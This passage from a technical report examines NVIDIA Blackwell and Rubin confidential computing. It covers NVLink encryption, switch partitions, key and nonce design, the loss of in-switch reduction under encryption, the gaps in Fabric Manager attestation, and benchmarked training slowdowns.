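Blackwell removes the detour through the copy engines. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, explains that its NVLink hardware can encrypt and decrypt at or near the full speed of the link. The compute cores can then presumably write to another GPU's memory much as they do without encryption, while the circuits encrypt the data on its way out. (Asad and Grunseid did measure a loss of speed between GPUs, and the switches lose some of their functions.)

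Traffic between the CVM and the GPUs still goes through bounce buffers, so the CPU encrypts it, while dedicated circuits encrypt the faster NVLink traffic.

NVLE puts the board traces back outside the trust boundary. If the encryption works as intended, a recorder on the board captures only ciphertext, and an attacker gains nothing by learning the NVLink protocol.

### Partitions and what the guest sees

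An operator can divide the GPUs in a server into partitions, groups whose members can exchange data over NVLink. Ubicloud, a cloud software company, describes this setup on a B200 server without confidential computing. Each tenant can rent 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs, so up to eight tenants can share the server. The GPUs in a partition keep their full NVLink speed and have no NVLink connection to GPUs in other partitions.

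CC mode appears to offer fewer options. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a packaged system for running AI programs inside CVMs, require the operator to assign all the GPUs to a single CVM in multi-GPU mode. The operator of an eight-GPU server can therefore give each CVM one GPU or give one CVM all eight. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe CVMs with "up to eight" Blackwell GPUs, which would also allow two or four.

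NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page also applies the rule to single-GPU mode. This is probably a mistake, since the August 2025 driver release notes allow several CVMs, each with one GPU, on one Hopper server. Asad and Grunseid ran some tests on four B200s, but they don't report whether the CVM had only four GPUs or had eight and used half.

A CVM with one GPU has no NVLink connections, so NVLE has nothing to encrypt. In a CVM with eight GPUs, NVLink connects the GPUs, and programs use them as usual.

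On a Hopper server, the four NVSwitch chips appear as PCIe devices alongside the GPUs, so a PPCIe guest receives twelve devices. On Blackwell servers, the switches sit behind a separate management device, and the guest doesn't see them. In *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, Nertney (2026) tells administrators to pass the GPUs to the CVM and run Fabric Manager on the host, which means software outside the CVM controls the switches. According to the guide, Fabric Manager can also run in the guest or in a separate maintenance VM.

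### From one GPU to eight

Blackwell GPUs reached customers before the software could use their encryption circuits. In its August 2025 release notes for driver version 580, NVIDIA limits CC mode on the B200 to one GPU per CVM and describes the limit as temporary. But in the same month, Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-GPU mode with encrypted NVLink as one that NVIDIA "currently supports".

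Forum reports matched the release notes. A user who had assigned eight GPUs to a confidential VM (CVM) reported that NVLink didn't show up at all, and was promised support in a coming release. Later in the thread, a user confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

That driver probably came out around the end of 2025, because Nertney updated the deployment guide for Blackwell in January 2026. The April edition lists the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU modes, and its only recorded change is to terminology, so the January edition probably covered both modes.

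According to NVIDIA's later documents, version 1.0.0 of its confidential containers system supports multi-GPU mode on the B200 as a finished feature. The Supported Platforms page lists both single-GPU and multi-GPU modes for the B200, while the H100 and H200 still need PPCIe for multi-GPU use. The RTX Pro 6000 supports only one GPU per CVM.

The B300 isn't in version 1.0.0, but NVIDIA's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the B200 and B300 both support NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA ran its B300 benchmarks on driver 595.71.05, the same version Asad and Grunseid used for their eight B200s. NVIDIA has since extended the design to 72 GPUs in its Rubin racks.

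On Blackwell, a CVM can't use encrypted NVLink without driver version 590 or later, even though the hardware supports it. Operators who set up Blackwell servers in 2025 should check which version they have.

### What NVIDIA has published about NVLE

PCI-SIG's standard for IDE specifies the packet format, the keys and the counters, so outsiders can look for mistakes in it, as Intel's engineers did. NVIDIA has published almost none of these details for NVLE.

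| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 256-bit AES-GCM for data entering and leaving the GPU, in a passage about PCIe | Whether NVLE uses the same cipher |
| Integrity | A statement that NVLink protection provides it | Tag size, and what happens when a check fails |
| Keys | No details | Who creates them, which chips hold them and how often they change |
| Packet format | No details | Packet size, and which fields stay readable |
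| Replay protection | A general description of message counters in CC mode | Counter length, and how NVLE handles packets that the link resends |
| Independent review | None | Any outside test of its security |

NVLink encryption probably uses AES-GCM. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's encryption engines use it on every path into and out of the GPU. That can't be true of every mode, since they also say that PPCIe leaves NVLink unencrypted. They treat the details of encryption algorithms and certifications as outside the paper's scope. NVIDIA says that the NVLink protection on its Grace Blackwell chips provides both confidentiality and integrity, which AES-GCM does.

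The missing details about keys matter most because they determine whether the switches must be trusted. If each pair of GPUs shares its own keys, the switches can forward packets without decrypting them, as with selective IDE. Eight GPUs make 28 pairs, so this would take 56 keys if each direction used a separate one. If each GPU instead shares keys with the switches, as with link IDE, the switches have to be within the trust boundary.

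Resent packets are another possible weak point. If NVLink resends damaged packets, the hardware should resend the same ciphertext, as it does under IDE, to avoid reusing a nonce.

No independent security review of NVLE appears to exist. Asad and Grunseid measured only its overhead. Gu and colleagues, who studied the PCIe path, describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary and difficult to inspect. Checking that the wires really carry ciphertext would require an NVLink recorder, so NVIDIA's secrecy hinders reviewers as well as attackers.

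### How long the nonces last

NVIDIA hasn't published NVLE's packet size. If each packet were 256 bytes and used one nonce, a Blackwell GPU sending at its full 900 GB/s would use up a 32-bit counter in about 1.2 seconds. The GPU could instead use several counters, each with its own key. The table shows how long they would last if it spread its traffic evenly over the seven other GPUs or its 18 links.

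| Counter length | One counter per GPU | One per receiving GPU | One per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1.2 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 48 bits | 22 hours | 6.5 days | 17 days |
| 64 bits | 166 years | 1,160 years | 3,000 years |

A 32-bit counter would work only if the hardware changed keys every few seconds without interrupting traffic. A 64-bit counter would not run out during the server's lifetime, and it would leave 32 of each nonce's 96 bits for other purposes.

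Some of those bits may be necessary. If all eight GPUs used the same key and started counting from 1, they would repeat one another's nonces from the first packet, however long the counter was. Putting the sender's number in the nonce would prevent this, and three bits are enough to distinguish eight GPUs.

Even with a 64-bit counter, the GPUs should change keys much more often than every 166 years, because they would encrypt so much data under one key. At 900 GB/s, an eavesdropper's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random noise would reach one in a million after 5.4 days, by the same formula as for the bounce buffer, $q^2/2^{129}$. The bounce buffer would take more than a year to reach that level.

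After a year at full speed under one key, the advantage would be about 0.5%. That wouldn't reveal any weights, but it is far above the level cautious designers accept. GPUs don't send at full speed all the time, and using a separate key for each receiving GPU would extend the 5.4 days to 38.

A training run can last for months, so NVLE needs a way to change keys during a run. NVIDIA hasn't published whether NVLE has one. Restarting the CVM between long jobs is a sensible precaution if a restart also replaces the NVLink keys, but NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that it does.

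## NVSwitch, in-network arithmetic and rack-scale systems

NVSwitch chips forward packets between GPUs. They can also copy one packet to several GPUs (multicast) and add up numbers from several GPUs in transit. NVIDIA calls this in-switch processing NVLink SHARP, or NVLS. It speeds up collectives but conflicts with encryption, because the switch has to read the numbers to add them.

### How the switch copies and adds

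A program places some GPUs in a multicast group and receives an address that refers to the same position in every group member's memory. When a GPU writes data to that address, the switch sends a copy to each member. When a GPU requests the sum at that address, the switch fetches a number from every member, adds the numbers and returns the total.

In an all-reduce on eight GPUs, each GPU can take charge of one eighth of the positions:

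1. Each GPU asks the switch for the totals in its eighth. The switch fetches the matching numbers from all eight GPUs, adds them and returns the totals.
2. Each GPU writes its totals to the group's address, and the switch copies them to all eight GPUs.

In the first step, every GPU supplies all of its numbers once. In the second, it sends its totals, which amount to another eighth. With $N$ GPUs, each one therefore sends

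$$1+\frac{1}{N}$$

bytes for every byte of the result, or 1.125 bytes when there are eight. A ring needs $2(N-1)/N$, or 1.75 bytes.

Suppose eight Blackwell GPUs run an all-reduce on 100 MB of data. At 900 GB/s, sending the data takes at least 194 µs with the ring and 125 µs with the switch. The ring also takes 14 steps instead of two, and the GPUs have to do the additions themselves.

An all-gather benefits less. Multicast lets each GPU send its shard only once, which cuts the bytes it sends from 0.875 to 0.125 per byte of the result. But each GPU still has to receive the other seven shards, so its incoming bandwidth limits the speed.

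Verma and Drean expect the largest gains in tensor parallelism, where an all-reduce follows each of the two main blocks in every layer. NVLS does little for expert parallelism, because each GPU sends different data to different places.

### Why the switch would need keys

AES-GCM encrypts by XOR, which doesn't mix with ordinary addition. Suppose GPU A holds the number 3, GPU B holds 5, and each number takes four bits:

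| | Number | Keystream | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A | 0011 (3) | 0111 | 0100 (4) |
| GPU B | 0101 (5) | 1100 | 1001 (9) |

A switch without keys can only add the ciphertexts, 4 and 9, which gives 13 (1101 in binary). The receiving GPU should end up with 8, the sum of the plaintexts. XORing 13 with A's keystream gives 10, with B's gives 1, and with both gives 6. Because addition carries between bits and XOR doesn't, no keystream that the receiver could compute in advance will reliably turn the switch's total into the correct sum.

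The authentication tag is a second obstacle. The switch can't compute a valid tag for its total without the key, so the receiver would reject the packet as tampered with.

A different cipher could let the switch add encrypted numbers. If A added 7 to its number and B added 12, wrapping around to 0 after 15 as a four-bit counter does, they would send 10 and 1. The switch would return 11, and the receiver could subtract 7 and 12, wrapping the same way, to get 8. This works only for whole numbers, but GPUs mostly exchange floating-point numbers, which store the digits and the position of the point separately. The cipher would also need a new way to detect tampering. Nothing NVIDIA has published suggests that it uses such a cipher.

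A switch can't add values encrypted with AES-GCM, but it can copy the ciphertext without reading it. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, however, only one recipient can decrypt the copies. Multicast would therefore need a key shared by the whole group and a separate message counter for the group.

### End-to-end and hop-by-hop encryption

Designers can encrypt traffic that crosses a switch either end to end, which gives keys only to the GPUs, or hop by hop, which also gives keys to the switch. These options are like selective IDE and link IDE, respectively.

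| | End-to-end | Hop-by-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds keys | GPUs | GPUs and switches |
| Plaintext inside the switch | No | Yes |
| In-switch addition | Impossible with AES-GCM | Possible |
| Recorder on a board trace or cable | Captures ciphertext | Captures ciphertext |
| Compromised switch | Can disrupt traffic but can't read it | Can read or change everything |
| Attestation of the switch | Not needed for secrecy | Essential |

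Hopper's PPCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, so the switches can still add the values they carry. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker at a switch might alter this traffic as well as read it. The attacker could change the totals in a training run, and without an authentication tag the GPUs would have no cryptographic way to detect the change.

According to Verma and Drean, CC mode turns multicast off on Blackwell because the switch is outside the trust boundary and can't work on plaintext. Asad and Grunseid also report that NVIDIA blocks it. The hardware itself supports multicast. NVIDIA's *NVLink Multicast*, a support page for virtual GPUs, lists both the B200 and the B300 among the boards that offer it.

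One would expect multicast to be lost if NVLE runs end to end, but the loss doesn't prove that it does. NVIDIA could have given the switches keys and still disabled multicast because customers can't attest the switches. Only a statement from NVIDIA about which chips hold the keys would settle the matter.

### Working without multicast

When multicast is unavailable, NCCL falls back to having the GPUs exchange encrypted data and do the additions themselves. It can use a ring, or a tree in which partial sums flow towards one GPU and the total flows back out.

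Since NVSwitch connects every GPU to every other, software can also skip the ring. In a two-step exchange, each GPU is responsible for summing one eighth of the data. It receives that eighth from each of the other GPUs, adds its own, and sends the total back to them. In a one-step exchange, each GPU sends all its data to the other seven, and every GPU computes the full sum.

| Method, for eight GPUs | Bytes sent per byte of result | Steps | Works in Blackwell CC mode |
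|---|---|---|---|
| In the switch | 1.125 | 2 | No |
| Two-step exchange | 1.75 | 2 | Yes |
| Ring | 1.75 | 14 | Yes |
| One-step exchange | 7 | 1 | Yes |

The one-step exchange suits very small messages, where delay matters more than volume. The two-step exchange takes as many steps as the switch but still sends 56% more data.

Losing multicast can also disable software that barely uses it. Developers often fuse several operations into one kernel so that the GPU doesn't have to store intermediate results. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, has a kernel that fuses an all-reduce with RMSNorm, a step that rescales a layer's output. In SGLang, a program for serving language models, this kernel needed a multicast workspace, so CC mode would have forced SGLang to run the two operations separately, which is slower.

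NVIDIA changed SGLang to put the workspace in ordinary shared GPU memory, as Verma and Drean describe. Asad and Grunseid ran a version with this change on eight B200s and found that SGLang's custom all-reduce used the same algorithm as it does without CC mode, without falling back to NCCL. Programs on different GPUs could share memory through CUDA's usual mechanism, which PPCIe forbids on Hopper.

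Verma and Drean recommend similar changes to other kernels that use multicast for only part of their work. The changes preserve the kernels' other optimisations, but the GPUs still have to do the additions and send the extra data.

### Who programs the switches

A switch forwards packets according to routing tables. On a Blackwell server, Fabric Manager fills in these tables and usually runs on the host, outside the customer's CVM.

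Yin and Wang studied this arrangement on a B300 server, where the host reaches the two NVSwitch chips through separate management network cards. Fabric Manager and a companion program called NVLSM set up a partition before the customer's CVM starts. The server had 15 predefined partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each and eight with one each. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

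Their tests got further with some partition sizes than with others.

| Partition | What worked | What they didn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | CUDA ran, the driver reported NVLE mode, and a GPU-to-GPU copy reached 510.4 GB/s | NCCL collectives |
| Two CVMs with two GPUs each, at the same time | Each CVM saw only its own GPUs | Resistance to a hostile host |
| Four GPUs | All four reported healthy NVLink connections | CUDA programs and NCCL collectives |
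| Two CVMs with four GPUs each, at the same time | Both started, and their GPUs passed attestation | CUDA programs |
| Eight GPUs | The server showed the expected connections | CUDA programs, copies and NCCL collectives |

The host's Fabric Manager kept out-of-date partition information, and this fault blocked the eight-GPU tests. Asad and Grunseid did run programs on eight B200s, so the fault doesn't seem to reflect a general limit of the technology.

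These results help resolve the conflict in NVIDIA's documents over partition sizes. Yin and Wang got encrypted NVLink working with two GPUs, so the rule that one CVM must take all eight probably applies to the confidential containers product rather than the hardware.

The 510.4 GB/s is about 57% of the B300's one-way NVLink bandwidth, if that is 900 GB/s as on the B200. Yin and Wang didn't measure the same copy with CC mode off, so their result doesn't show whether encryption caused the shortfall. The measured rate is about 45 times the 11.3 GB/s that one context could copy from the host to a B300. With NVLink disabled, NCCL fell back to ordinary network software and reached about 10 MB/s.

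### The gap in attestation

A customer with a B300 partition can attest the CVM and the GPUs, check that CC mode is on and see whether the NVLink connections look healthy. Yin and Wang found that the customer can't verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables. The host controls all three, even though confidential computing is supposed to keep the host outside the trust boundary.

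This problem doesn't affect a CVM with a single GPU and no NVLink connections, but it does affect customers who need several GPUs, and Yin and Wang argue that cloud companies should tell them so.

They suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate virtual machine that customers can attest, signing the routing tables, and eventually attesting the NVLink network the way TDISP attests PCIe devices. NVIDIA already allows the separate virtual machine, but that helps only if the customer can check what is running there. A customer who rents the whole server might be able to run Fabric Manager inside the CVM, which would remove the need to trust the host's copy.

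### What a hostile route could achieve

Suppose the host's operator wants a customer's weights and reprograms the switches. What the operator gains depends mostly on whether the switches have keys.

| Change to the routing | Only GPUs hold keys | Switches hold keys too |
|---|---|---|
| Send packets to another customer's GPU | That GPU gets ciphertext it can't decrypt | The switch could encrypt the data for that GPU and so reveal it |
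| Send packets to the wrong GPU in the same job | The GPU rejects them if each pair has its own key, but might accept them if all share one | The GPU might accept them |
| Drop or delay packets | The job slows down or stops | The job slows down or stops |
| Reorder or resend packets, with help from an altered switch | Message counters should expose it | An altered switch could already read and forge packets |

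If NVLE is end-to-end, a bad route should send only ciphertext to the wrong place. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial of service outside the threats CC mode covers, so a route that stopped the job wouldn't break any promise NVIDIA makes. NVIDIA hasn't explained how NVLE's counters work, and the flaws in PCIe's IDE standard show that packet-ordering rules are easy to get wrong.

The operator could also learn about a model from its traffic patterns. With tensor parallelism, a model with 80 layers would produce about 160 all-reduces for each token, and their size depends on the model's width. Someone who can count bytes at the switches might be able to estimate the model's depth and width, which would be useful to a competitor but would reveal far less than the weights.

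The more serious danger is in how the GPUs agree on keys. If they exchange keys through the switches and each checks only that the other is a genuine NVIDIA GPU, a hostile operator could route the exchange to a genuine GPU in the operator's own CVM. That GPU would receive a valid key and could read whatever the customer's GPU sent it. The customer's CVM could prevent this by choosing the keys itself and sending them to its GPUs over the encrypted sessions it already has with them, or by giving each GPU a list of its partners' identities.

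NVIDIA hasn't published which method it uses. If the CVM controls the keys, the lack of attestation for Fabric Manager mainly threatens reliability, but if the GPUs rely on Fabric Manager to identify their peers, that gap threatens the weights.

### Why racks make the choice harder

A GB200 or GB300 rack joins 72 Blackwell GPUs through nine trays of NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA lists the total NVLink bandwidth as 130 TB/s. The links run through cables, which are easier to tap than board traces, so encryption matters more than in an eight-GPU server.

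In-switch arithmetic matters more too. The table compares an all-reduce across eight GPUs with one across 72.

| | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent per byte of result, ring | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Bytes sent per byte of result, in the switch | 1.125 | 1.01 |
| Saving from using the switch | 36% | 49% |
| Steps in a ring | 14 | 142 |

NVIDIA advertises a fourfold gain in "bandwidth efficiency" from SHARP with FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. The gain likely comes from in-switch addition, which nearly halves the traffic, and from one-byte numbers, which halve it again compared with two-byte ones. If so, losing NVLS would give up the saving from in-switch addition, but the GPUs could still exchange one-byte numbers.

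End-to-end encryption also needs many more keys in a rack than hop-by-hop encryption. Seventy-two GPUs make 2,556 pairs, which would need 5,112 keys if each direction had its own. Each GPU would store 142 of them. Hop-by-hop encryption would need only one pair of keys for each link between a GPU and a switch, or 36 keys for a GPU with 18 links. A single key for the whole rack would be simpler, but the GPUs would then have to avoid repeating one another's nonces, and one compromised GPU would expose all the traffic.

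Switch trays are also replaceable. NVIDIA's *Version 582.16(Windows)* (2026), release notes for a January driver, describes support for running a rack at reduced bandwidth after one switch tray fails or is removed. If the tray held keys, the customer would need to attest its replacement before letting traffic through, whereas a tampered tray would carry only ciphertext if the keys were held only on the GPUs.

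The same release notes introduce two modes for moving GPUs between partitions in a rack. The default multi-tenancy mode requires a GPU to be reset before it joins another partition, while the "trusted" mode does not. A reset is safer when the partitions belong to different customers, because it gives each customer a GPU in a clean state. "Trusted" apparently means that the partitions' users trust one another, and it has nothing to do with encryption. The operator selects the mode in Fabric Manager, so this is another setting that the customer may not be able to verify.

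### GB200 and GB300 racks

NVIDIA's eight-GPU limit for encrypted NVLink on Blackwell applies to servers, not racks. The GPUs in its 72-GPU racks are the same generation and also have protected links, but that doesn't mean NVIDIA supports encrypted NVLink across all 72.

The host processor is another obstacle. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that CC mode needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. GB200 and GB300 racks use NVIDIA's Grace processors, which have neither.

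*Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, advertises NVIDIA's confidential computing for both the HGX B300 and the GB300 rack, including support for confidential virtual machines and containers. It lists the two products' features together, so the claim may be true only of the B300 server. Until NVIDIA documents rack-scale confidential computing for the GB300, customers should assume they can't keep a model confidential across all 72 GPUs.

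### Vera Rubin NVL72

NVIDIA makes a much stronger claim for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it launched in January 2026 with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, an NVIDIA article republished by a partner company, describes it as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, which implies that the GB200 and GB300 racks didn't qualify. At a briefing covered in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA credited the Vera processor's confidential computing features, which fits the idea that the Grace processor kept the earlier racks from qualifying.

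StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the protection covers the processors, the GPUs and the whole NVLink network, "with every bus encrypted in transit". VentureBeat's launch coverage also reported that the rack encrypts every bus. On its current product page, NVIDIA promises a "unified security domain" that spans the GPUs, the processors "and interconnects". It also promises performance close to that of an unencrypted rack, which it credits to NVLink-C2C, the fast link between processors and GPUs.

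None of this explains what happens inside the switch. If "interconnects" includes the NVSwitch chips, they may hold keys, add numbers as usual and need attestation. If it means only the links, the switches could be outside the trust boundary, as on Blackwell, and a confidential job would lose NVLS at the scale where it helps most. The promise of nearly full speed would be easier to keep with in-switch arithmetic, but this is weak evidence for the first reading, since NVIDIA made similar promises for Blackwell without in-switch arithmetic.

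NVIDIA lists the platform's seven chips as "in full production", and Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, reported seeing a rack run OpenAI's workloads in July. That rack was in NVIDIA's own laboratory, however, and a working rack isn't evidence that anyone has turned on encryption across it. No public benchmark or security review of the confidential mode seems to exist.

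| 72-GPU rack | NVLink encryption across the rack | In-switch arithmetic with encryption on | Status of the confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | No documented 72-GPU mode | Unknown | Undocumented |
| GB300 | No documented 72-GPU mode | Unknown | Advertised by Supermicro without details |
| Vera Rubin | Claimed by NVIDIA | Unknown | Announced; hardware in production, no public tests |

NVIDIA has since added Confidential Bare Metal, which provides confidential computing without virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates its launch to 21 October. It lets AI developers run their models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses. According to NVIDIA's product page, the developer operates and verifies the environment, and the hardware's owner stays outside the trust boundary.

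This could narrow the gap that Yin and Wang found, because a developer who controls the host could also control a copy of Fabric Manager running there. In a rack, however, the switches are in separate trays, so the developer would also need to control or attest those trays. NVIDIA's description doesn't cover this.

### UALink

NVLink's main open competitor is UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link), a standard for connecting AI chips made by different companies. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's built-in encryption with AMD's Helios rack, which relies on open standards including UALink, but doesn't report whether Helios encrypts the traffic between its GPUs. An open standard is easier for outsiders to review, but a UALink switch, like an NVSwitch, can't add up values encrypted with AES-GCM unless it has the keys. Its designers therefore also have to choose between trusting the switch and leaving the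 additions to the GPUs.

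## The cost in training and serving throughput

With NVLink encryption on, GPUs send less data per second and each transfer takes longer to start. How much this slows a job depends on how often its GPUs exchange data, how much they send each time, and how well its software overlaps communication with computation.

### NVLink bandwidth and delay

Asad and Grunseid tested NVLink on four B200s with CC mode off and on.

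| Test | CC mode off | CC mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by a copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by a copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by the compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write by the compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| NCCL all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| NCCL all-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
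| Time for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The bandwidths in the first four rows are far above what one GPU can send, so they are probably sums over the 12 sender–receiver pairs among four GPUs. If so, a copy-engine read runs at about 764 GB/s per pair with CC mode off and 673 GB/s with it on.

Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both collectives, but the speeds they give work out to losses of 16% for the all-reduce and 13% for the all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other. They don't say whether NCCL used multicast when CC mode was off. If it did, the 16% includes the effect of losing multicast as well as the slowdown from encryption.

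Verma and Drean ran a similar test on B300s and also on H200s, whose NVLink traffic is in plaintext even in confidential mode.

| | B300 (NVLink encrypted) | H200 (NVLink in plaintext) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth kept on large transfers | 89% | 94% |
| Delay added to each exchange of up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |

The H200s, which had no encryption on the wire, lost about half as much bandwidth as the B300s but had almost the same delay. Verma and Drean conclude that most of the delay is a fixed overhead of starting an operation between GPUs in CC mode. They attribute it to NVIDIA's closed firmware, which they couldn't inspect.

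These results are compatible with the claim, in the reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that the encryption hardware works at or near link speed. The reply's other claim, that performance wouldn't degrade, is wrong for CC mode as a whole.

For most transfers, the added delay matters more than the lost bandwidth. At the per-pair speeds above, the lower bandwidth adds 0.18 ms per gigabyte. A small write takes 10.8 µs longer, which is as much time as the lower bandwidth adds to a 60 MB transfer. When a model generates text for 32 users, an all-reduce might carry only half a megabyte, so nearly all of its extra time comes from the added delay.

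### Training results

Training is much slower when the links have no encryption circuits of their own. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied data parallelism with GPUs that encrypt every message before it leaves the package. In a ring all-reduce, both the sender and the receiver do cryptographic work at every step, and a ring with more GPUs has more steps. Sending fewer, larger messages helped, but training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs still took 3.03 times as long as without protection. (Verma and Drean found only one earlier paper on multi-GPU Hopper, and it used emulated drivers. If this is that paper, real hardware might behave differently.)

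The slowdowns on Blackwell are much smaller. Asad and Grunseid report extra time, while Verma and Drean report lost throughput, so the table gives each result both ways. If a step takes 24% longer, the GPUs complete 1/1.24, or 81%, as many steps in an hour, a 19% loss of throughput.

| Team and GPUs | Model and method | Extra time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 8 B200s | 41-billion-weight dense model, bf16 | 13% | 12% |
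| Same | Same model, FP8 | 24% | 19% |
| Same | 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 11% | 10% |
| Verma and Drean, 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% | 21% |
| Same | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% | 30% |
| Verma and Drean, 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% | 18% |
| Same | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% | 32% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and bf16 stores each number in two bytes. Asad and Grunseid trained in-house models with Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for large training jobs. They split the dense model across all eight GPUs by tensor parallelism and the other model by expert parallelism. They don't say how many runs each figure is based on.

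Verma and Drean fine-tuned public models with ready-made recipes from NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel. They ran each mode once and took the median speed after a warm-up, typically over 80 to 100 steps. A difference of a few points between two rows could therefore be due to chance, but a loss of 20 or 30% is too large to be explained that way.

LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by freezing its weights and training a small set of added ones. CC mode slowed LoRA more than it slowed full fine-tuning on both machines. Verma and Drean attribute this to CC mode adding roughly the same time to each step of either method, which is a larger share of a LoRA step because LoRA does less arithmetic.

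The numbers for Llama fit this well. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, split evenly between tracing the error through the layers and working out the changes to the weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the arithmetic for the weight changes, so its step should take about two thirds as long. If CC mode adds the same time to both methods, the ratio of the slowdowns gives the ratio of the step times, and 27 divided by 42 is 0.64. For Gemma the ratio is only 0.46, so something else probably differed between those recipes.

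### Testing the encryption explanation

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Their own measurements allow a check. Suppose communication fills a share $f$ of each step and encryption cuts its bandwidth by a fraction $b$. Communication then takes $1/(1-b)$ times as long while everything else stays the same, so the step grows by

$$f\left(\frac{1}{1-b}-1\right)$$

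The table shows the $f$ needed to produce each slowdown. The three columns use the 10% loss that Asad and Grunseid report, the 16% loss calculated from their all-reduce speeds, and the 18% loss they measured when the compute cores did the copying, which was the largest they measured.

| Training run | Extra time | $f$ if $b$ = 10% | $f$ if $b$ = 16% | $f$ if $b$ = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, bf16 | 13% | 119% | 71% | 59% |
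| Dense, FP8 | 24% | 217% | 130% | 108% |
| Mixture of experts | 11% | 100% | 60% | 50% |

Communication can't take up more than 100% of a step, so lower bandwidth can't explain the FP8 result at any of these values. At the printed 10%, it can't explain the bf16 result either.

A 71% share for the bf16 run isn't strictly impossible, but it would require implausibly fast GPUs. With CC mode off, each GPU averaged 627 trillion arithmetic operations per second over the whole step. To do them all in the remaining 29% of the time, it would have had to run at about 2,160 trillion per second. Yin and Wang measured 1,574 trillion on the newer B300 when it did nothing but multiply large bf16 matrices. At that speed, even the 59% share in the last column would leave time for almost nothing except matrix multiplication.

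Encryption is an even weaker explanation for Verma and Drean's results. If communication filled the entire step, the drop in bandwidth they measured would make training 12% slower on the B300s and 6% slower on the H200s. Training actually slowed by 27 to 42% on the B300s and 22 to 48% on the H200s. The H200s don't encrypt NVLink, so other parts of CC mode must cause their slowdown.

In these tests, the B200 bandwidth figures come from four GPUs, but the training runs used eight. Bandwidth might fall more with eight, but to explain the FP8 result it would have to fall by at least 19%, even if the GPUs spent all their time communicating.

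### Lost multicast and fixed delays

Losing multicast could explain much more of the bf16 result than encryption can. CC mode stops Blackwell's switches from adding numbers in transit, so each GPU in an eight-GPU all-reduce has to send 1.75 bytes per byte of the result instead of 1.125. With 11% less bandwidth as well, a large all-reduce takes about 75% longer. If communication takes up just 18% of the step, that is enough to slow training by 13%.

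That share is plausible. Assuming the usual six operations per weight for each token, the GPUs' computing speed and the length of each step imply that they processed about 280,000 tokens per step. Asad and Grunseid don't publish the model's shape, but a typical dense model of this size has about 50 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers per layer. In training, tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. These would produce about 930 GB of results per step. If the switches do the additions, each GPU would send about 1,050 GB, which takes 1.4 seconds at 764 GB/s, or 10% of the 13.95-second step. Collectives rarely reach the full speed of the links, so the true share could easily be near 18%, but it is very unlikely to be near 71%.

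Fixed delays can explain only a small part of the slowdown in this run. CC mode added 1.85 seconds per step, and at 15 µs per all-reduce, that would require more than 120,000 all-reduces. A model with 50 layers makes 200 all-reduces for each batch of tokens it processes, so the software would have had to split every step into about 600 batches of fewer than 500 tokens. With a more typical 4,096 tokens per batch, the delays add only about 0.2 seconds per step.

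The loss of multicast can't explain the slowdown in other runs. Expert parallelism relies on all-to-all exchanges, which multicast doesn't speed up, but the mixture-of-experts model still lost 10% of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid point out that sending tokens to their experts involves many small writes, which the delay affects most. On Hopper, data passes through the switches in plaintext, so they can still do the additions, yet Verma and Drean measured their largest loss on that hardware.

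Fixed delays are the best explanation for the fine-tuning results. The Llama recipe's name indicates that it used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Short examples probably meant fewer tokens per step than in Asad and Grunseid's runs, so there was less arithmetic to hide the delays. The delays also include slower kernel launches, which Verma and Drean found took roughly four times as long in CC mode on Blackwell and two and a half times as long on Hopper. They don't publish step times or batch sizes, so nobody else can calculate how much each delay contributed.

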